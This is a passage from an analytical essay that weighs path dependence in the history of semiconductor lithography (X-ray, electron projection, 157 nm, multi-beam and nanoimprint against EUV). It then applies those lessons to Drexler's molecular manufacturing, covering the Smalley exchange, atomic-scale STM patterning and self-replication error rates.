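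This answer is too optimistic, because everyone choosing A is also a stable outcome. Anyone who moved to B alone would get only 4. Their argument about ownership is better. If a company holds the patents on B, it can pay the first users to accept a loss and earn the money back from later ones. Arthur's model leaves this out because nobody in it owns the technologies.

Arthur had acknowledged several of these simplifications, but he did not think foresight would necessarily help avoid lock-in. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he wrote that rational expectations about other people's choices can make it more likely. He had explained in his 1983 paper that when a technology's value depends on who adopts it later, even a poorly founded belief about the winner can become self-fulfilling.

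David (1999) answered at greater length in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*. He called his critics' reasoning circular because they assumed that if a market had made a costly mistake, someone would already have corrected it for profit. He also argued that increasing returns remove any general reason to expect the best technology to win, so those who say it did should have to prove it. He is right that the general reason is gone, but that leaves the question open, and showing that a particular losing technology was better still takes evidence.

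David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, also rejected the three degrees. He used path dependence to describe how a process unfolds, and held that a locked-in outcome may be the best one available. He pointed out that the third degree, as his critics used it, requires that everyone would gain from switching even after all the costs of arranging the switch. Rational people would be unlikely to stay in such a situation for long, so the definition itself makes examples rare.

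He also thought his critics overlooked the money people spend on making a poor choice tolerable. In lithography, the extra masks and process steps of multiple patterning might be such a cost. But they count as a loss from path dependence only if a different earlier decision could have produced a successor to immersion sooner.

### How chipmakers differ from Arthur's adopters

In Arthur's model, adopters choose alone, cannot wait, and ignore what later adopters will do. But advanced chipmakers are few and know each other's plans. In the example above, lock-in takes 18 adoptions on average, while only four customers were running 0.55 NA machines in September 2026. With so few buyers, the random order in which they choose matters less than what each large buyer decides. These companies also shared a roadmap, voted on the candidate technologies, and paid for research. When EUV was late, they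 waited and added exposures on the immersion machines they already had.

In the model, a technology improves only when someone adopts it. But EUV improved for about two decades before any factory used it in volume production, because Intel, ASML, governments and others paid for the work. Funding can therefore improve a technology without adoption, at least for a time.

Lithography fits two of David's three conditions well. Tools, masks and resists have to match, and they get better or cheaper as more factories use them. The third condition, irreversibility, fits less well because chipmakers buy new tools for new generations of chips, and seven of the ten newcomers that Adner and Kapoor studied displaced the market leader. Rivals get another chance with each generation, though software, design rules and the need to match installed machines make that chance smaller.

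Arthur's point about expectations carries over best to lithography. Khan (2017) notes in *Scaling Moore's Wall* that scholars regard Moore's law, the forecast that chips would keep growing rapidly in complexity, as a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies worked to keep to it. A vote for one lithography method could work similarly. Resist and mask makers would invest in the winner because they expected chipmakers to buy it, and their work would make it more worth buying. Well-informed buyers who act together can therefore avoid an accidental lock-in, but they can also cause lock-in by agreeing on the wrong method.

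EUV's history also supports the argument about ownership. ASML and its customers spent heavily for years on a machine that was not yet profitable, in the hope of recovering the money later. But an owner can do this only if it is rich or can persuade others to share the risk. Even if nanoimprint had been the better investment, it is far from certain that a company as small as Molecular Imprints could have raised billions of dollars to prove it.

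### A verdict on each rival

The three degrees of path dependence apply only where more than one outcome was possible. If physics ruled a method out, the order of events did not matter, so the method's failure was not path dependent.

The industry probably lost nothing by choosing optical lithography over X-ray. IBM's long and expensive X-ray programme never produced a machine as fast as an optical one, and the masks became harder to make as optics improved. Records showing that mask makers around 1990 could have met the tolerances at a competitive cost would suggest an avoidable loss. If a start-up such as Substrate now makes X-ray lithography profitable, the case might count as second-degree path dependence, but only if its success rests on techniques that IBM could have developed in time.

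Abandoning electron projection was no loss, and its failure shows little sign of path dependence. The machines needed a higher beam current to work faster, but raising the current blurred the image, and even Nikon could not make them fast enough. This assessment would change if someone found a design, feasible by about 2001, that kept 35 nm lines sharp at a current high enough to process about 80 wafers an hour.

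The abandonment of 157 nm light was at most first-degree path dependence, meaning that it caused no loss. Immersion lithography at 193 nm printed finer lines than dry 157 nm lithography and reused most of the existing materials. Showing a loss would require evidence that the missing 157 nm lenses, pellicles and resists would have been ready by about 2007, and that 157 nm light with a suitable immersion liquid would have saved enough repeated exposures to cover its cost.

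**Multi-beam direct write** is undecided between no loss and second-degree path dependence. MAPPER ran out of money before anyone could tell how fast such a machine might become. In 2005 most experts expected a niche product, so there is no sign that chipmakers knowingly passed over a better option. A multi-beam machine that wrote wafers at a competitive cost would be evidence of a loss, while a rich company's failure to get past a few wafers an hour after years of trying would be evidence against one.

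Nanoimprint is the best candidate for a second-degree loss, though only in flash memory. Canon's quick progress after 2014 suggests that earlier spending might have produced a usable machine while Toshiba still needed finer lines. The case depends mostly on how long templates last. Production data from an independent user showing 1,000 wafers per template, with few faults, would strengthen it, while confirmation of the 50-wafer figure would nearly rule it out. A third-degree loss would require evidence that Toshiba or a toolmaker had concluded by about 2009 that nanoimprint would be profitable, and that the project then failed because it lacked partners.

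None of the five has been shown to be a third-degree loss, partly because, as David complained, the test is so demanding. It requires evidence of what companies knew and could have arranged, and most of the records that would provide it are private.

### Whether SEMATECH backed the wrong methods

One weakness of coordination by large buyers is that they may prefer whatever suits their existing business. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, chipmakers outside SEMATECH criticised it for concentrating on mainstream technology. Cypress Semiconductor, a leading critic that made specialised chips, objected to SEMATECH's focus on the standard silicon technology used for memory and other mass-market products.

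The complaint was about types of chip, but it can be extended to rival forms of lithography. Members that made chips in huge volumes would ask for high throughput and see less value in direct write, which saves the cost of masks on small orders. The article describes an industry that does not want disruption and considers radical change only when it cannot progress otherwise. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded nanoimprint and reflected electron beams, partly because the military needs specialised chips in small numbers, but it paid only to prove that these methods were feasible. The article calls the next stage, turning a feasible method into a production tool, "a bet-the-company proposition".

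SEMATECH's record on lithography only partly supports the criticism. Its two favourites in 1998, EUV and SCALPEL, both differed radically from the tools then used in factories. It seems to have favoured methods that suited high-volume production over methods that resembled existing ones.

A defender of SEMATECH could reply that dividing the money among more methods might have left the industry with no successor. Intel's Peter Silverman had made a similar point about EUV and electron projection, and the later cost of EUV supports him. If EUV needed $14 billion, the lower of the published estimates, an equal split with electron projection would have given each method $7 billion, and both might have stopped short of production. Chipmakers would then have had to rely on immersion lithography with more and more exposures.

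The danger of splitting funds justifies choosing one production tool, but it is a poor reason for neglecting the other methods at the start. The $250 million that Intel and its partners promised the American laboratories in 1997 was less than 2% of $14 billion. At that price, the industry could have taken another method or two through a similar stage without much harm to EUV. Buyers can also use cheap early research to decide which method deserves the expensive development.

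Nanoimprint and multi-beam writing received early research money, but they lacked a customer willing to pay for years of delays. SEMATECH could have helped to find one, but it had no power to make Intel or Samsung pay.

### Physics, investment and coordination

Physical limits best explain why electron projection and single-beam wafer writing failed, and they partly explain why X-ray and nanoimprint lithography lost. They explain the failure of multi-beam writing less well, because no known physical law prevented it from going faster.

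Self-reinforcing investment in photolithography explains why rival methods had to meet a standard that kept rising, which hurt small companies such as MAPPER most. But the industry still dropped 157 nm light and adopted EUV, so past investment did not decide everything.

Deliberate coordination explains why the industry supported EUV for more than a decade after it missed its targets, when no other method got the same patience. Agreement was not enough for a method to succeed, since the industry also broadly agreed on 157 nm light around 1999, but the materials were not ready. Coordination determined which methods got a long trial, while physics limited what the money could achieve and past investment in optics made it harder for those methods to succeed.

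David's 1999 paper sets two conditions for a deliberate choice to count as path dependence. The industry must have had more than one stable path it could have taken, and the decision makers must have given little weight to the consequences that interest people now. The choice of EUV over electron projection fits neither condition well. It is doubtful that electron projection could have supported mass production, and chipmakers weighed the issues that later mattered, such as throughput and the number of generations each method could serve.

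Toshiba moved to 3D flash because of a problem with the memory cells, not with lithography, yet the change took away much of nanoimprint's most promising market.

The US government's refusal to let Nikon join EUV LLC fits David's description best. There is no sign that officials considered whether a single company would end up supplying every EUV machine. ASML might have become the only supplier anyway, since Nikon later left EUV because of the cost, but access to the American research might have made Nikon a stronger competitor.

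## What the record says about molecular manufacturing

In 1986, the year Kinoshita presented his EUV results to a doubtful audience, the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build products by guiding reactive molecules into place. According to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he predicted that they would exist within 30 years. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, but nobody has yet built an assembler. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the reason is chemistry, engineering or politics.

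### Drexler's proposal

Drexler, in *Nanosystems* (1992), analysed the physics of such machines and described a factory made of them. He called the goal molecular manufacturing, and later, in *Radical Abundance* (2013), atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, summarise the design. The factory would weigh about 1 kg and make a 1 kg product, some 20 cm across, in about an hour:

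1. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules, sorts them and turns them to face the right way.
2. Molecular mills, in which belts and rollers press molecules together, build them into blocks 0.1 to 1 µm wide.
3. Robot arms join the blocks into parts, and larger arms join those into still larger parts. The whole process has ten stages.

The smallest arms would perform about a million operations a second. Drexler reasons that a part moving at the same speed over a path a million times shorter can repeat its motion a million times as often. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each device places a million atoms a second, one at a time, the factory would need about 14 quadrillion devices to place them all in an hour.

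Estimates of molecular manufacturing's economic effect vary widely. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* describes production ten times faster than today's at a tenth of the price. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) reports that the nanotechnology writers J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas each estimated that a mature form of the technology could rebuild every American building, road and vehicle in a week.

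Drexler worked backwards from the factory to a series of simpler machines that would lead to it. Chemists would first make building blocks that assemble themselves in liquid, or position small blocks mechanically. They would use these to build crude machines that work in liquid, and those machines would help build better ones that work in a vacuum or inert gas and handle diamond-like materials. The last step would be to go from microscopic factories to large ones.

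### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would crowd the reaction site and bond to whatever they carried. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters that followed.

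Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. He compared this to how enzymes work.

Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. He thought this ruled out silicon crystals, steel and most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had a dry equivalent in mind, he said, it belonged to "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

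Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices, rather than water, would bring molecules together. They would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. With suitable molecules, he expected a million steps a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

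Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley asked a good question about the list of reactions, and in 2003 neither man had the experimental results to answer it.

### The 2006 assessment

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things. The committee also considered Drexler's broader idea of molecular manufacturing. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's report, found that his arguments used accepted science but that hardly anyone had tested the key concepts. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of molecular manufacturing. It compared the work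 to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which proved right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to lithography at the atomic scale, because researchers had already patterned silicon one atom at a time. But it saw "a vast gulf" between those experiments and a factory. If the smallest printed feature continued to halve every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years.

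Half of that time has now passed. Halving the 90 nm of 2006 four times gives 5.6 nm. With k1 at 0.4, the resolution formula gives lines of about 16 nm for a single EUV exposure at an NA of 0.33, and 10 nm at 0.55. Lithography is therefore roughly four to eight years behind the committee's trend. Even if it catches up, printing atom-sized lines on a surface is much less than building a solid object atom by atom.

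### Three separate claims

Drexler claims that physics permits such a factory, that a practical route to it exists, and that the factory would displace existing industry.

The history of lithography is of little help in judging whether molecular manufacturing is physically possible, because the chemistry is different. It offers some guidance on which arguments about limits to trust. The "light barrier" of the 1960s and later forecasts like it were based on the lenses and factory practice of their day, and they failed. The limit on electron projection, which Bell Labs had measured on a working machine, held. Nobody has measured Smalley's limit or Drexler's error rates on a working assembler.

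The lithography record is more useful for judging the practical route to molecular manufacturing, because it shows how much work can remain between a demonstration and a production tool. Electron beams drew 14 nm lines in 1961, but chipmakers still do not use them to print wafers in volume. EUV took decades to reach production, even with the support of the largest chipmakers.

The history of lithography bears most directly on whether molecular manufacturing could displace existing ways of making chips. Rival methods that printed finer lines lost because of throughput, defects, alignment or cost, and any molecular factory that sold to the same customers would have to compete on the same measures.

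### Patterning silicon atom by atom

The committee had in mind hydrogen depassivation lithography, which uses a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope holds a very sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons jump across the gap. The surface is silicon covered by a single layer of hydrogen atoms, and the current from the tip knocks chosen atoms off. Other substances can then react with the bare silicon underneath. Physicists use this to place single phosphorus atoms for experimental quantum computers. Joseph Lyding, whose group developed the method in the 1990s, wrote in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) that after 30 years it was still the only tool for making things on silicon surfaces with atomic resolution.

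Zyvex, which describes itself as the first molecular nanotechnology company in the United States, has turned to this kind of lithography. Its successor Zyvex Labs sells a control system that automates the writing. The system divides the surface into pixels 0.768 nm wide, each covering four silicon atoms. Zyvex Labs' *ZyVector* (2021) gives a speed of 26 pixels a second in the precise mode. A square centimetre contains 1.7 × 10¹⁴ such pixels, so:

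1.7 × 10¹⁴ pixels / 26 pixels per second = 6.5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 207,000 years

Other published speeds give the following times for one tip to cover a square centimetre:

| Source | Speed | Time for 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, precise mode | 10 nm a second, 0.768 nm line | 410,000 years |
| *ZyVector*, precise mode | 26 pixels a second | 207,000 years |
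| *ZyVector*, coarse mode | 520 pixels a second | 10,300 years |
| Zyvex Labs' proposed faster scanning | 2 µm a second, 0.768 nm line assumed | 2,100 years |

The experiment in *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) tested a new way of controlling the tip and was not designed for speed. In the first three rows, a pattern that fills a third of the surface would take about a third as long. A current EUV tool exposes a square centimetre in about a fortieth of a second, though with much coarser detail.

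The obvious remedy is to use many tips. At 26 pixels a second, patterning a square centimetre in an hour would take 1.8 billion tips, spaced less than a quarter of a micrometre apart. At the faster speed it would take 18 million. Zyvex Labs argues that tips have an advantage over multi-beam machines because electrons go straight from each tip to the surface, so electrons from different tips do not repel one another. That removes the limit that hampered electron projection, but someone would still have to make millions of atomically sharp tips and keep them sharp. Zyvex Labs' own engineers helped write *From STM to Lithography Tool* (Owen, Randall and colleagues), which calls today's microscopes "painfully slow", unreliable and difficult to use.

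### Placing carbon by mechanical force

An STM removes hydrogen with an electric current, while Drexler wanted to make bonds by positioning molecules. The experiments closest to his proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, both longtime advocates of molecular manufacturing.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, turned the usual arrangement upside down. They scattered tall molecules over a flat surface and held a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acted as a tip. The molecules also carried the building material, a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the researchers placed each pair as follows:

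1. They used an electric pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive spots.
2. Away from that site, a second pulse stripped the iodine from a molecule and exposed its carbon.
3. They switched off the voltage and moved the chip towards the molecule, going 0.05 nm closer on each attempt, until carbon bonded to silicon.
4. They pulled the chip away. The bond between the carbon and the rest of the molecule broke, and the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

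The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. It also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-atom chains. Of 351 attempts, 327 worked, and success rates ranged from 84 to 97% depending on the step.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues at the same company worked on bare silicon. The same kind of molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The team then replaced one of the molecule's germanium atoms with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. The researchers used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, forming an L-shaped pattern.

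These results answer part of Smalley's objection. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and mechanical motion made and broke the bonds. But he was right that pushing molecules together is not enough, since the outcome depended on the molecule's design and how the surface was prepared. The list of reliable reactions is still very short.

The company wants to commercialise the technology, and Blue and colleagues have not released their underlying data, so independent replication would be valuable. The technology is also far less reliable than a factory needs. If each carbon pair has a 93% chance of success, a nine-pair pattern has a 52% chance of coming out right the first time, and a hundred-pair pattern has less than a 0.1% chance.

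### Missing support or missing proof

One possible lesson from lithography is that even a feasible method can stall for decades without complementary technologies, money and early customers. Nanoimprint is the best example, and atomic patterning seems to be another. On this view, molecular manufacturing should start with a product that existing industry can use. SPIE made a similar point in 2008, saying that new methods would have to work alongside optical lithography because so much capital was tied up in it.

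Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography* proposes using a scanning tunneling microscope to make templates for nanoimprint. The microscope would write the pattern, a deposited layer of titanium dioxide would protect it, and etching would carve it into silicon. The company's first attempt, about ten years earlier, produced features of 8 to 10 nm, and it is now aiming for 5 nm. Slow writing is more acceptable for templates, as it is for masks, but covering a full 26 by 33 mm field in ten hours would still take about 15 million tips, even at the faster scanning speed. The plan also depends on nanoimprint, which has not yet been adopted for advanced chips.

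EUV partly supports this lesson, since it had money, suppliers and committed customers. But X-ray lithography failed even though IBM was both its funder and its customer. Such backing helps a workable method, but nobody yet knows whether a molecular factory can be made to work.

Hall draws the opposite lesson in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018, according to Mercatus Center's *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*). He argues that molecular manufacturing is feasible and that funding politics held it back. In 2000 President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme. Its planners had written about building things atom by atom, but once the programme started, it defined nanotechnology as the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nm, which also covered powders, coatings and much else.

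Hall says established materials scientists relabelled their work to win the money and attacked the original field's reputation. He calls this the Machiavelli Effect. Works in Progress mentions that the change may also have come from official fear of "grey goo", the runaway self-copying machines Drexler had described.

Hall extends the argument to public research funding in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes him saying that central funding makes it easier for "cadres, cliques, and the politically skilled" to take over a field. He also cites an OECD finding that government-funded research correlates negatively with economic growth. This correlation cannot show that the funding slowed growth.

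EUV's history fits some of this, since government reviewers dismissed an early proposal and Intel kept the research going when federal money ran out. But government laboratories had done much of the early work, so public funding also helped a radical idea survive. EUV's supporters also had a working demonstration by the early 1990s, before Intel and its partners promised their $250 million, while Drexler's supporters had only calculations.

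It is also misleading to cite EUV as evidence that doubted technologies eventually succeed. Of the five candidates in 1997 to replace DUV, only EUV reached mass production of advanced chips.

Critics at the time doubted explanations like Hall's. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepted that the politics might have been as bad as supporters said, but questioned whether lack of money was the obstacle to experiments. A contributor to The New Atlantis pointed out that researchers had done a lot of work on STM chemistry, some of it probably with money from the federal programme, and had found it harder and less useful than expected.

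CBN Nano offers a more direct test, because it got substantial funding. In 2019 the Government of Canada announced C$40 million for the company (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*). BetaKit put the whole project at C$220 million, of which C$180 million came from CBN Nano's sister company, which prints banknotes and passports. Seven years later, the project has produced the kind of demonstration that the National Research Council asked for in 2006. That supports Hall's view that more money would have brought such experiments sooner.

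The record gives much less support to the idea that politics prevented a working assembler from being built. The $250 million promised for EUV in 1997 led to a full-scale prototype within about four years, while the Canadian project has so far arranged 18 carbon atoms. The comparison is unfair because EUV's developers could start from existing lasers, mirrors and lithography machines, but the lack of such a head start is also a reason to expect molecular manufacturing to take longer at any given level of funding.

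### A factory that makes its own parts

The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that a molecular factory might not need existing industry. A lithography tool depends on many outside suppliers, but Drexler's factory could in principle make all of its own parts. Freitas and Merkle calculate that it could copy itself in about an hour. Twenty doublings would turn one 1 kg factory into about 1,000 tonnes of factories in less than a day. A technology that grew this fast could do without the incumbent's suppliers and soon surpass its accumulated experience.

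Copying is also essential to the proposal. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a single device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Drexler's simplest assembler, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, has about 20 million atoms. If most of those atoms are carbon, going from one assembler to a kilogram of them takes about 61 doublings, or two months at one doubling a day.

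For the objection to succeed, supporters would first have to show that the system can make every part it needs, including the reactive molecules that do the building. If it made 99% of its own mass, 1,000 tonnes of factories would still need 10 tonnes of parts from outside, probably the hardest ones to make, so growth would again depend on suppliers.

The system would also have to make very few mistakes. Suppose that copying the simplest assembler takes one operation per atom and that any error ruins the copy:

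| Error rate per operation | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|
| 7 in 100 (placing carbon, 2026) | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in about 500 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 14% |
| 1 in 100 million | 82% |

Drexler set the maximum error rate for this assembler at about 1 in 100 million, and expected mature systems to reach 1 in a million billion. The 2026 error rate for placing carbon is about seven million times higher than his limit. The 163 successful silicon removals are a better result, but a run of that length is compatible with a failure rate of almost 2%. Correcting errors would make a higher error rate acceptable. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one of their reactions had left behind, but they first had to image the surface to find it.

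Somebody would also have to build the first self-copying system with existing tools. Until then, developers would need microscopes, vacuum chambers, specially made molecules and years of funding, so lithography's lessons about complements and patience would still apply. Bacteria show that molecular machinery can copy itself, some in 20 minutes. But they work in water, as Smalley pointed out, and Works in Progress warns that a natural example can mislead. Birds, for example, proved that flight was possible, but successful aeroplanes do not flap their wings.

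A working factory would also depend on the existing economy for purified feedstock, power and cooling, and a chipmaker would still want its products to work with the rest of the computer. Hall (2024), in *Nanotechnology*, concedes that bottlenecks are especially common where revolutionary technology meets existing manufacturing. He advises readers not to expect even the 20-minute doublings of bacteria, and suggests that the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every year and a half, is a more realistic possibility. That pace would still change the whole economy dramatically, but it would give established firms years to respond.

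Hall also expects AI to shorten the route, because it should make complex systems cheaper to engineer. This is plausible for a factory with so many parts to design, and AI could also help chemists find better tool molecules. But as the National Research Council said in its reply to Drexler, calculations cannot establish the error rates and speeds that real machines will reach, so AI would help most if it also sped up the experiments. In Cowie and colleagues' procedure, for example, the microscope has to take a new image each time the chip moves 0.05 nm closer.
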